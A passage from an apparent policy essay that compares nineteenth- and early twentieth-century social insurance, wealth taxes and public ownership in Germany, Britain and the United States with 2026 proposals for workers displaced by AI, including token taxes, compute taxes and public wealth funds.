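It is hard to measure whether the law won over any workers, because the people it insured were also the socialists' main voters, and socialist support was already growing along with industry. *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting, 2025) addresses this by comparing places where the law newly insured many people with places where it newly insured few, adjusting for the number of blue-collar workers. About 35 percent of blue-collar workers in Prussia already had health insurance through an employer or guild, so the law changed little for them. That share was about 60 percent in textiles but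 only 18 percent in construction and timber. The data cover 229 constituencies and seven elections from 1874 to 1890.

Before the reform, socialist support in the two sets of places followed similar trends. Afterward, each additional percentage point of the population newly insured under the law raised the socialist vote share by about 0.8 points. Bismarck's allies, the conservatives and national liberals, seem to have lost votes in the same places, though that estimate is less certain.

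In 1884, the socialists gained an extra 1.6 points in constituencies one standard deviation above the average in newly insured people. The party's average gain was 2.05 points, so Kersting says the reform explains about 80 percent of that gain. The comparison shows that the effect was large, but it cannot support his percentage or show how many votes the party would have won without the reform, because it misses any effect that was the same everywhere.

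The 1884 election took place before the insurance started, so gratitude for benefits or disappointment with them cannot explain how people voted. Kersting thinks the socialists kept the credit because voters already associated them with social reform. Bismarck helped them by admitting in parliament that even this modest progress would not have happened without social democracy and the fear of it. The socialists quoted the remark in their campaigns.

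The party also used the insurance system to organize workers. Workers could join mutual funds, which they ran themselves without employer contributions. By 1885, about 800,000 had joined, almost a fifth of all insured workers, even though membership cost more. The party held over 1,000 events to recruit for these funds.

The ban reduced socialist support no more than the benefits did. Kersting finds no loss of votes, and possibly a gain, in the 30 constituencies where the authorities had closed a socialist organization. However, Thomson (2020) argues in *Authoritarian Repression and Electoral Opposition* that expelling socialist leaders from their home districts held the party back, at least until local branches adapted. Removing organizers may have worked better than closing organizations.

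In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party, and Bismarck resigned soon afterward. By 1912, when they became the largest party in parliament, they had become less radical. Kersting finds suggestive evidence that this change began with the reform, as the party's elected members turned toward practical improvements. So Bismarck failed to take votes from the socialists but may have helped make them less revolutionary.

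### Fewer deaths

The reform clearly succeeded as a health measure. Bauernschuster and colleagues compared death rates among blue-collar workers and their families with those of public servants, who also tended to live in towns but whose benefits did not change. Mortality in the two groups followed similar trends from 1877 until the insurance began. By 1900, the insurance had reduced blue-collar mortality by an estimated 6.2 to 11.4 percent, between a quarter and nearly half of the group's total decline.

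These figures depend on the number of people in each occupation, which Prussia counted only in 1882, 1895 and 1907, so Bauernschuster and colleagues had to estimate the years between. Young, healthy people moving into industrial jobs could also have lowered the death rate there. A second method avoids this problem by comparing whole counties according to how many blue-collar workers they had before the reform, with adjustments for age. By this estimate, the insurance reduced deaths by 0.83 per 1,000 people, or 16.5 percent of the overall decline to 1904.

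This second estimate is safer, and the effect is still large for a program that directly covered about 15 percent of the population.

Doctors had few effective drugs at the time, but they could teach families how infections spread. Without insurance, seeing a doctor could cost more than half a week's wage. Deaths from tuberculosis fell by 27 percent, decades before there was a cure. Mortality fell more where funds spent more on doctors, but not where they spent more on sick pay, their largest expense. In Germany, access to a service seems to have saved more lives than cash payments did, which is relevant to the design of cash benefits for displaced workers.

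### Britain copies and changes the model

Britain began with compensation for workplace accidents. The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made employers in several dangerous industries pay injured workers half their usual earnings, up to £1 a week, without proof of fault. Employers could buy insurance but did not have to. An act of 1906 extended the rule to most other workers.

The Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 used general taxation instead of insurance to pay up to five shillings a week to people over 70 with low incomes. Recipients did not need a record of contributions, which helped women who had worked at home or for very low wages. But Parliament excluded people who had recently received poor relief or had habitually failed to work, so officials still judged who deserved the money.

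David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor of the exchequer, visited Germany in 1908 to study its social insurance system. The National Insurance Act of 1911 provided medical care and sick pay for most manual workers. Each week a man paid fourpence, his employer threepence and the state twopence. The flat rate took 1.7 percent of the wages of a man earning 20 shillings a week, but only 0.8 percent of the wages of a man earning 40.

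The act also created the first national system of compulsory unemployment insurance. It covered about 2.25 million workers in industries such as shipbuilding and construction, and paid seven shillings a week for up to 15 weeks a year. Workers who quit without good reason or went on strike could not claim the benefit. But claimants could turn down a job vacant because of a strike, or one in their own district that paid less than they normally earned, without losing the benefit.

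The British reforms had much the same political purpose as the German ones. In 1895 the Conservative politician Arthur Balfour called social legislation the "most effective antidote" to socialism. By 1911 the Liberals were also worried about the new Labour Party, but unlike Bismarck, they did not try to ban their rivals on the left.

### What American employers gained

In the United States, an injured worker generally had to sue and prove that the employer was negligent. The claim could fail if a coworker had caused the accident, if the worker had known about the danger, or if the worker had been careless too. A few workers won large awards, but many received little or nothing.

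Around 1910 this system became riskier for employers. According to *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment*, state laws and court decisions were weakening employers' defenses, while more people worked in dangerous industries. Unions had meanwhile lost faith in reforming the old system. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that 43 states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921, with support from workers, employers and insurers. Employers had to provide medical care and replace up to about two-thirds of lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, workers generally gave up the right to sue.

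Employers' support for the new system is surprising because they paid accident victims and their families roughly one and a half to three times as much as before. A hypothetical example shows how they could still gain. Suppose 20 workers are injured. Under the old system, one of them wins $5,000 and legal costs are $2,000. Under the new system, each worker receives $400, or $8,000 in total, with almost no legal costs. The employer pays $1,000 more but no longer risks losing five lawsuits in a bad year. If slightly slower wage growth then saves the employer $2,000, the new system costs $1,000 less than the old one.

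*The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900–1930* (Fishback and Kantor 1998) finds that wages fell to offset part of employers' costs for workers' compensation. Workers in effect bought part of their own insurance, though it was probably better than any they could have bought alone. In other work, Fishback and Kantor found that nonunion workers gave up much more in wages than union members did. The official split of contributions between workers and employers can therefore be misleading, because an employer with enough bargaining power can recover its share by lowering wages.

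German employers also came to like compulsory insurance. Large industrial firms valued it because rivals could no longer undercut them by leaving workers uninsured. Seats on the sickness funds' boards gave employers a way to resist union influence. Such reform relieved hardship without requiring owners to give up much control, which helps explain why it spread.

### What happens when wages shrink

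Most of these systems took their money from wages. If a levy on wages has to pay for all benefits, then

levy rate = benefits as a share of national income ÷ labor share

Suppose benefits cost 15 percent of national income. The table shows what happens if AI reduces the labor share from 60 to 40 percent.

| Share of national income | Labor share 60% | Labor share 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 15 | 15 |
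| Levy on wages | 25% | 37.5% |
| Wages left after the levy | 45 | 25 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 60 |

The levy on wages rises by half even though benefits cost no more than before, and owners pay none of it, although their share of income has grown. A levy on all income would stay at 15 percent. With a labor share of 52.8 percent, roughly the current American figure for business output, a levy on wages would have to be about 28 percent. American payroll taxes for pensions and old-age health care now take 15.3 percent of most wages.

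Benefits would probably cost more as wages shrank, because more people would need them. Insurance works best when few people need to claim at once. If a fund pays unemployed workers half the average wage, those still working must pay 2.6 percent of their wages when unemployment is 5 percent and 21 percent when it is 30 percent. During the Depression, a dispute over how to pay for unemployment insurance brought down Germany's coalition government in 1930, and a proposed cut in unemployment benefits split Britain's Labour government in 1931.

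Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) notes that the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so a shift of income toward capital would leave the government with a smaller share of a growing economy just as the need for income support rose. A benefit system for large-scale job displacement would need revenue from taxes on something other than wages.

### Proposals for displaced workers in 2026

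AI has not yet caused a general jobs crisis. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and an analysis by Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, found no significant effect of AI on the labor market so far, according to Fortune (2026). Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues for helping workers now, even though the size of the problem is uncertain. Most proposals use one of three kinds of payment.

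Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. Unemployment insurance pays people while they look for work, and several proposals would make it last longer. A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, with no conditions. The table compares the three for someone who used to earn $80,000 a year. It assumes that wage insurance covers half the lost pay for two years, unemployment insurance replaces half of former pay, and the basic income is $1,000 a month.

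| Payment per year | Takes a $50,000 job at once | No job, first year | No job, third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Unemployment insurance, 26 weeks | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Unemployment insurance, 52 weeks | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Basic income | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

Wage insurance suits an economy that still has jobs, and extended unemployment benefits suit a long recession. Only a basic income would keep paying people if work never returned. It is also by far the most expensive of the three. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP, although it could replace some existing benefits.

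Anthropic's framework, from June 2026, would introduce measures in stages as unemployment rises:

- **About 5 percent.** Wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them. The government would also expand personal investment accounts.
- **About 10 percent.** Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace of displacement, provided they apply to every company.
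- **Above historical peaks.** Longer and broader income support, with payments moving toward the same amount for everyone. Anthropic lists a basic income as a possibility but does not yet endorse it.

The evidence is better for some of these measures than for others. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, but studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Extended unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic. There is no comparable evidence on a permanent national basic income in an economy that needs few workers.

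The plan's main trigger, an unemployment rate, is a weakness because it would have missed the ruin of Britain's handloom weavers, most of whom kept working as their pay collapsed. Anthropic acknowledges that pay can fall while people keep their jobs, and says governments should also watch wages and labor's share of income. But making a fall in wages a second trigger in law would be better than leaving the response to officials' judgment.

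Amodei is more definite about a basic income and suggests funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to economic policy research, though Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, found few details when the company announced it.

In April, OpenAI proposed a safety net that would expand automatically once disruption passed set thresholds. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also includes health and retirement benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Litan offers an alternative with cost estimates in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. President Donald Trump said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public, but gave no plan for how people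 would receive the money.

Fortune (2026) reports that some critics see OpenAI's ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning that generous talk about benefits distracts from the absence of binding rules. Bismarck's example suggests taking this criticism seriously, since he offered insurance partly to avoid demands he liked less. But his insurance still saved lives, which suggests that a bad motive need not spoil the result. A fair test of a company's motives is whether it supports a specific tax on itself. Anthropic says it is ready to pay its "fair share", but its framework only lists taxes that might become necessary.

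### Can an income give people power?

None of the three payments would give recipients any say over which models a company builds, who may use them or how much compute it owns. Recipients could also come to depend on whoever pays. A legislature can cut a benefit, and people who no longer work cannot strike to get it back. If most of the money came from a few AI companies, the government would have a strong reason to keep those companies profitable.

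German workers had somewhat more control than this. They helped elect the boards of the sickness funds, and by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in the insurance system and related institutions, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008). These posts let them run clinics and sick pay but left factory owners in charge of the factories.

Paying contributions also made people feel entitled to their benefits. President Franklin Roosevelt insisted on payroll contributions for American pensions so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". If AI shrinks wages, taxes on companies or capital could fund benefits instead, but recipients who have paid nothing in may find it harder to defend them. The British pensions of 1908 suggest that such benefits can last, since general taxes funded them and governments kept them,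 though by 1918 most of their recipients could also vote.

Defenders of generous benefits reply that secure income is a form of power, because people who can pay the rent can refuse bad terms. Jacobin's *Building the Welfare State Is About Building Democracy* (2020) argues that the left can build workers' power even through welfare meant to protect the existing order. The German mutual funds are a good example, as is the British rule of 1911 that let unemployed workers turn down strikebreaking jobs without losing benefits. American unemployment insurance has had a similar rule since 1935.

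How much a payment helps people refuse bad terms depends on its conditions. Wage insurance pays only those who accept a lower wage, so it makes a bad offer easier to accept and may let employers offer less. Unemployment insurance helps people who have been laid off wait for a better job, but it usually excludes people who quit. A basic income would support people who quit or went on strike. A weaver who earns 40 a day and receives a basic income of 15 a day would keep the 15 during a strike and could hold out longer.

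German sickness insurance does not appear to have raised wages. Kersting found that wages grew no faster where the reform newly insured more people. This is unsurprising, because half pay during an illness does not help a healthy worker turn down a job. A payment large enough to live on might do more to raise wages.

It could do so only while employers needed workers, because an owner loses nothing when a worker refuses a job that an AI system can do more cheaply.

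## Taxes on large fortunes and public ownership

A government can still tax an owner who no longer needs workers, or it can buy the owner out. A tax takes part of what owners earn or leave to their heirs, but they continue to run their companies. Public ownership can give the government both the profits and control of the company. Before 1914, national governments taxed the rich cautiously, while British towns often bought out local monopolies.

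### Death duties and the People's Budget

In 1894 the Liberal chancellor of the exchequer, Sir William Harcourt, needed money for a larger navy, according to the Journal of Liberal History. He raised part of it through a new estate duty, a tax on everything a person left at death, with higher rates for larger estates. A 1934 newspaper article, *Death Duties*, explains that heirs to land had previously paid tax only on the value of its rent during their lifetimes, whereas Harcourt taxed the land's full value. Within ten years the duty was raising £17 million a year.

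Harcourt's duty raised money but did little to break up fortunes. Its top rate was 8 percent, on estates above £1 million, or about £116 million in 2025 prices, according to the IEA's *A Taxing Inheritance* (2026). A family whose remaining wealth grew by 4 percent a year would recover the loss in just over two years. The top rate later rose to 85 percent, and recovering from that at the same growth rate would take 48 years.

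The budget of 1909, which its supporters called the People's Budget, went further. David Lloyd George had to find about £16 million, including £8.75 million for the new old-age pensions and nearly £3 million for warships. The Conservatives and their allies wanted to raise money from tariffs, including some on imported food. Lloyd George raised most of it from the rich. The general rate of income tax rose from 5 to 5.8 percent, and people with more than £5,000 a year also paid a new supertax of 2.5 percent on everything above £3,000. The tax on an income of £10,000 a year rose from £500 to £758.

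*The 'People's Budget' A Century On* (Murray, 2009) describes how carefully the budget was designed to spare the middle class. About three-quarters of income-tax payers saw no increase, and those with children and modest incomes paid less.

By convention the House of Lords did not interfere with budgets, but in November 1909 it rejected this one by 350 votes to 75. The election that followed left the Liberals with 275 seats and the Conservatives and their allies with 273, so the government needed the votes of the 82 Irish Nationalists. They wanted to end the Lords' veto because it stood in the way of self-government for Ireland, and they voted for the budget once the government had committed to ending it. The Lords passed the budget in April 1910.

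After a second election, the government threatened to create enough new lords to outvote its opponents, as in 1832. The Lords then passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*. They lost the power to reject money bills and could delay most others for only two years. The new taxes were modest, but great landowners could no longer veto higher ones.

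The budget's land taxes, which had caused much of the anger, failed. Officials had to value all the land in the country, and the taxes cost more to administer than they raised. Parliament repealed them in 1920 and refunded the money.

### The American income tax

Congress passed a peacetime income tax in 1894, partly to replace revenue lost from lower tariffs. The tax was 2 percent of income above $4,000, or roughly $90,000 in recent money (Bishop-Henchman, *Income Tax Ruled Unconstitutional in Pollock v. Farmers Loan Trust Co*). One opponent complained that it gave the wealth of the thrifty "to the shifty and the sluggard" (Annenberg Classroom, *Sixteenth Amendment Timeline*).

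The Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895, by five votes to four. The Constitution required Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Court held that a tax on income from property was direct. Under this rule, two states with a million people each would owe the same amount, for example $1 million. If one had $100 million of taxable income and the other had $50 million, the tax rate would be 1 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second. The ruling in practice prevented Congress from taxing the rich this way, because rates would have been highest in the poorest states.

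Reversing the decision took a constitutional amendment. Conservative senators helped propose one in 1909, largely to head off an immediate income tax. They expected too few states to ratify it, but enough had done so by February 1913. The first income tax under the Sixteenth Amendment had a top rate of 7 percent, on income above $500,000. A federal estate tax followed in 1916, with the support of the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie, according to Washington Monthly.

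### Votes, war and the top tax rate

In 1913 the top income tax rate was below 10 percent in both Britain and the United States. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and asked what made them rise. If poor people vote to tax the rich, rates should have risen once all men could vote.

Countries that gave all men the vote did not soon tax the rich more heavily. In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, the law professor Daniel Hemel reports that in 1900 the average top income tax rate was lower in countries where all men could vote than in other countries. Nor did the rate rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Weak tax offices are a poor explanation, because inheritance taxes are easy to administer and show the same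 pattern. Scheve and Stasavage's separate study of inheritance taxes, *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, finds little evidence that extending the vote raised them and strong evidence that mass mobilization for war did.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing countries that mobilized large armies for the First World War with countries that did not.

| Average top income tax rate | 1913 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
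| Countries that mobilized | 4% | 63% |
| Countries that did not | 10% | 17% |

The rate rose by 59 percentage points in the first group and 7 in the second. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that the vote committed the rich to sharing their income. Voting may still have been necessary for high taxes, but it was not enough to produce them.

Scheve and Stasavage attribute the jump to an argument about fairness. The state had conscripted young men but not capital, and owners were profiting from war orders, so supporters argued that heavy taxes on the rich would compensate. In Britain, the Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth". Such arguments made up less than 6 percent of claims about tax fairness in Parliament before the war and 62 percent during it.

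Hemel objects that this explanation leaves out bargaining power. Armies of that era needed millions of men, and only ordinary families could supply that many, so they could demand a lot in return. Speeches about fairness may only have disguised this bargain. Wars also left huge debts, and governments may simply have taxed the people who had money.

*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) tested the debt explanation by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt, though some towns lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev used the home addresses of 839,626 dead soldiers to estimate the death rate among conscripts in 509 constituencies. For each additional percentage point in the death rate, left-wing parties gained 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections from 1918 to 1935. MPs from the worst-hit constituencies were also more likely to vote for progressive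 taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives.

Debt cannot explain those local differences, though Tchaouchev accepts that it probably helped to raise taxes nationally. The result also counts somewhat against Hemel's argument, since the army no longer needed the men by then. But anger did not always lead to higher taxes on the rich. Dorr and Shin find in *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020) that mass war raised these taxes only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

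Scheve and Stasavage do not expect a repeat, because drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary. If they are right about fairness, the most promising case for taxing AI fortunes is that the public helped create them, for example through government research and subsidized data centers. On that basis, it would be easier to justify taxing the companies that received the help than taxing everyone who is rich. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that the bank bailouts of 2008 were a reason to tax Silicon Valley.

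### Gas, water and trams

Gas and water were natural monopolies, because a rival would have had to dig up every street to lay a second set of pipes. British towns often bought the gas company instead of taxing it. A tax would have left the company free to overcharge.

Birmingham bought its two gas companies in 1875 and its waterworks in 1876, under its mayor, the screw manufacturer Joseph Chamberlain. Chamberlain ran the gasworks for profit and used the money to improve the town, but thought the council should sell water at cost because people's health depended on it. A private owner would have had little reason to treat the two differently.

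The council gained control at once, but it had to spend part of the profit on interest. Suppose a gas company earns £60,000 a year and the town buys it for £1 million, borrowed at 4 percent. The town pays £40,000 a year in interest, which leaves £20,000 for lower prices or new sewers. The former owners give up the £60,000 income but have £1 million to invest elsewhere, so buying a monopoly at a fair price ends its owners' power over customers but leaves their fortunes intact.

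Parliament set harsher terms for tram companies. Under an act of 1870, a town could buy a tram line after 21 years for the value of its track and equipment, with nothing added for future profits. Glasgow took over its trams in 1894, then cut fares and shortened the staff's hours. But the rule also discouraged investment, because a company nearing the end of its 21 years had little reason to pay for electric trams that the town could soon buy cheaply.

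Councils could also misuse a monopoly. If a council used gas profits to cut local property taxes, poor families who cooked with gas were subsidizing homeowners. But voters could remove the council, and shareholders in London could not take the pipes away.

An AI developer is harder to take over in this way. The data center stays where it is, but researchers can leave, and anyone who has a copy of the model can run it elsewhere. Paying the full market price would also leave the owners as wealthy as before, with cash instead of shares. Publicly owned data centers are more like municipal gas. A government could build its own instead of buying a company, and decide how much compute goes to universities, hospitals or small businesses.

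### What Carnegie and Rockefeller gave away

In an 1889 essay, Carnegie argued that the rich should give away their fortunes while they were alive. He gave about $350 million, including the money for some 2,500 libraries. A town that wanted a library had to provide the land and promise to spend an amount equal to a tenth of the gift each year on running it. John D. Rockefeller gave away more than $500 million, much of it for medical research, public health and universities.

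These gifts did a lot of good, but they did not change how the two men's companies treated workers. In 1892 Carnegie's company locked out the union at its Homestead steelworks in Pennsylvania. Strikers fought a gun battle with hired guards, the state sent troops, and the union collapsed. Twelve-hour shifts remained normal, and steelworkers who would have preferred an eight-hour day to a library had no way to choose it. In 1914, a year after Rockefeller set up his foundation, militia and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About 20 people died, many of them children. The Rockefellers controlled the largest of the companies the miners were striking against.

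### Amodei's essay and voluntary restraint

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei writes that Carnegie and Rockefeller felt a strong obligation to society and that this spirit is increasingly missing today (quoted by cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*). The essay adds that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". It also warns of "personal fortunes well into the trillions", according to Angelo (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

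Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion in January. At that value, they would give away about $21 billion in total and each keep about $740 million. Most of their peers are far less generous. Krugman cites Forbes' finding that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel have given away almost none of their wealth. But Anthropic's founders choose who receives the money and when, and a donor can give away the value of shares while keeping the voting rights.

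According to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO warns tech titans not to dismiss the public's AI concerns*, Amodei's essay calls for taxes as well as generosity. The taxes could be general or aimed at AI companies, and he warns that failing to pass them in time will lead to badly designed ones. Reforming politicians reasoned similarly in 1831, when they judged it better to make a moderate concession then than a larger one later. In general, though, Amodei treats voluntary action as the easy choice and wants government to impose the least burden that will do the job.

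Vlad Tenev, who runs the share-trading app Robinhood, replied that Amodei was worried about the wrong apocalypse, and that the real danger was economic power in the hands of AI's Silicon Valley backers. Hoffman (2026), in *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*, points out that Tenev would gain if small investors could buy shares in AI start-ups, but agrees with him about the danger. Google was worth $23 billion when it first sold shares to the public in 2004, so ordinary investors could share in nearly all of its later growth. Anthropic reached the value Google had at age 15 without selling any shares to the public.

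*When Power Writes the Rules*, from the little-known newsletter deepbitcheesebrew, criticizes Amodei's later policy essay more sharply, arguing that it deals with risk and wealth but never with the concentration of power that its own logic implies. The criticism fits the proposals, because donations, capital gains taxes and a basic income would all move money without changing who decides what Anthropic builds. But it is unfair to Amodei's wider views. He told a podcast in February that power had concentrated in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and called this uncomfortable.

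### Taxes on tokens, compute and profits

The table compares the main proposals for reaching AI wealth.

| Proposal | What it taxes or transfers | Who sets the terms | How a company or owner could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Sales of AI use to consumers | The customer's government | Run a model privately, or bundle AI into another product |
| Compute tax | Calculations on AI chips | The data center's government | Build data centers abroad |
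| Excess profits tax | Profit above a normal return | The government where the company reports profit | Report profit elsewhere, or overstate capital |
| Public wealth fund | Shares | Voting shareholders, if the fund has no votes | Pay no dividends, or move the business to a new company |
| Worker ownership | Shares held for workers | Workers or their trustees, if the shares have votes | Hire contractors instead of employees |
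| Founders' pledge | Whatever the founders give | The founders | Delay, or give to a foundation they control |

AI developers often charge by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on that charge, paid to the country where the customer is. This would bring revenue to countries with no AI companies of their own and stop developers from avoiding the tax by moving their servers.

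A developer could still cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it processed or by counting them differently. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the reported numbers against their own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model itself. The first two checks do not yet work reliably, so the tax would at first depend on the third, which developers will resist most. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would escape all three. Britain's land taxes failed because of a similar measurement problem.

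Irwin and colleagues would also exempt businesses that buy AI from other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. This would leave a large gap in the tax. A person who chats with a model at home would pay it, but a law firm that replaced its paralegals with the same model would not. The authors want to remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers, but that advantage matters most in the cases they exempt.

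A compute tax would instead charge for the calculations that chips perform. Officials could measure these more easily, but the tax would fall whenever software improved. If a developer produced the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, it would pay half the tax for work that displaced just as many people. It would also have a strong reason to build its next data center abroad.

An excess profits tax comes closest to the gains from market power. Britain introduced one in 1915 and by 1917 was taking 80 percent of profits above their prewar level. The largest AI developers are too young to have a useful earlier level, so a modern version would probably compare profit with a normal return on capital:

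tax = rate × (profit − normal return × capital)

Suppose a tax takes 50 percent of any profit above a normal return of 10 percent on capital. A company with $200 billion of capital and $50 billion of profit has $30 billion of excess profit and owes $15 billion. If it persuades officials to count its models as another $100 billion of capital, it owes only $10 billion. It can also reduce the tax by selling its software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying to use them, as many technology companies already do.

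Taxes on owners have different gaps. Amodei suggests a higher capital gains tax, but owners pay it only when they sell. A founder can keep the shares and borrow against them, and under American law the heirs owe no income tax on gains that built up before the founder's death. An estate tax might collect little from AI founders for decades, since many are in their thirties or forties.

Wealth taxes avoid the wait, but owners can move to escape them. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported in May that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed a proposed state tax on billionaires, while Tom Steyer, a billionaire running to succeed him, supported it. Washington Monthly recommends that states act together so that the rich cannot avoid the tax by moving to another state. Countries would also need to coordinate, but the United States has already threatened tariffs against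 governments that tax its technology companies' digital services.

### Shares with and without votes

A public wealth fund would own part of AI companies on behalf of citizens. It could buy shares, accept them in place of tax, or receive them in return for subsidies. The type of share determines what the fund gains.

Suppose a fund holds 10 percent of a developer's shares, all non-voting, and the company pays $20 billion in dividends. The fund receives $2 billion, or about $7.50 for each American adult. The fund has no say over which models the company releases, what it charges, whom it serves or how much it pays in dividends. If the other owners decide to spend all the profit on data centers, the fund receives nothing that year, though its shares may become more valuable. If the company increases its total shares by a quarter by selling new ones to others, the fund's stake falls to 8 percent.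 The owners could also put the next model in a new company in which the fund has no shares, unless the original agreement prevents it.

A government's votes as a shareholder give it less influence than their number suggests. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls more than half the votes because his shares carry extra ones, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. A government may also agree to limits on how it votes. When the United States took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

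The New Republic argues for worker ownership, and in particular for giving displaced workers part of the capital that replaced them. Ordinary employee share plans would not achieve this. For example, a displaced paralegal's former law firm does not own the model that now does the work, and the developer that owns it never employed the paralegal.

Sweden once considered a plan that could have reached such people, because it relied on a common fund. In 1976 its main union federation adopted a proposal by the economist Rudolf Meidner. Each year, large companies would keep their cash but issue new voting shares worth 20 percent of their profits to union-run funds. A company whose annual profits were 10 percent of its value would increase its number of shares by 2 percent a year, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years.

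This would have transferred both income and control, so business owners organized one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history against it. The government passed a much weaker version, which limited each fund to 8 percent of the votes in any company, and the next center-right government abolished it in 1992. An AI developer facing such a plan would have decades to move its headquarters or shift its profits before it lost control.

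A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions but no income. The United States government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese rival, and can use it to block plant closures or a move abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block a sale of the company or the transfer of its models to another country. Together with a 10 percent stake, it would give the public an income and a limited say, but the government would then profit from a company it was supposed to regulate.

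## How long reform took

In Britain, about fifty years passed between the spread of mechanized cotton mills and the first law that officials enforced in them. The table lists this delay with eleven others. A law counts as enforced once officials or courts regularly applied it, and as broad once it covered most industrial workers or large companies. The numbers in parentheses are years since the date in the second column.

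| Measure | Technology or business form spreads | First law | First enforced law | Broad coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acts, Britain | 1780 | 1802 | 1833 (53) | 1878 (98) |
| Factory acts, Germany | 1840 | 1839 | 1878 (38) | 1891 (51) |
| Factory acts, United States | 1820 | 1836 | 1879 (59) | 1938 (118) |
| Union rights, Britain | 1780 | 1824 | 1875 (95) | 1906 (126) |
| Union rights, Germany | 1840 | 1869 | 1890 (50) | 1918 (78) |
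| Union rights, United States | 1820 | 1898 | 1926 (106) | 1937 (117) |
| Antitrust, Britain | 1900 | 1948 | 1956 (56) | 1965 (65) |
| Antitrust, Germany | 1890 | 1923 | 1958 (68) | 1973 (83) |
| Antitrust, United States | 1880 | 1890 | 1904 (24) | 1914 (34) |
| Social insurance, Britain | 1780 | 1897 | 1898 (118) | 1911 (131) |
| Social insurance, Germany | 1840 | 1883 | 1884 (44) | 1889 (49) |
| Social insurance, United States | 1820 | 1902 | 1911 (91) | 1935 (115) |

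German dates before 1871 refer to Prussia or the North German Confederation. The early American dates for factory acts and accident insurance are when the first state acted, and those for unions and antitrust are when Congress acted. The 1898 and 1926 union laws covered only railway workers. Britain and Germany tolerated cartels for decades, and neither controlled mergers until after the Second World War.

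Half of the twelve measures took 59 years or longer to reach enforcement, and half took 98 years or longer to reach broad coverage. No country was fast at everything. Germany was quick with insurance and slow with antitrust, and the United States was the reverse.

Once legislators had acted, relief from hardship usually arrived sooner than limits on owners' power. The first enforced law on social insurance came one year after the first law in Britain and Germany, and nine years after it in the United States. For laws on factories, unions and monopolies, the gap was between 8 and 51 years. People who are owed money come forward to collect it, but owners who have to give something up can wait until an inspector or a judge makes them.

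### Other starting dates

The starting dates are rounded and debatable. For factory acts, unions and social insurance, the date is roughly when mechanized textile mills had become common. For antitrust, it is when combinations of companies controlled whole industries, which Standard Oil did by 1880, German cartels by about 1890 and the merged British companies by about 1900.

Counting from each country's first mill moves Germany from fastest to slowest. Arkwright's mill at Cromford opened in 1771, a German copy near Düsseldorf in 1784, and the first successful American mill, in Rhode Island, in 1790. Enforced factory laws followed 62 years later in Britain, 94 in Germany and 89 in the United States.

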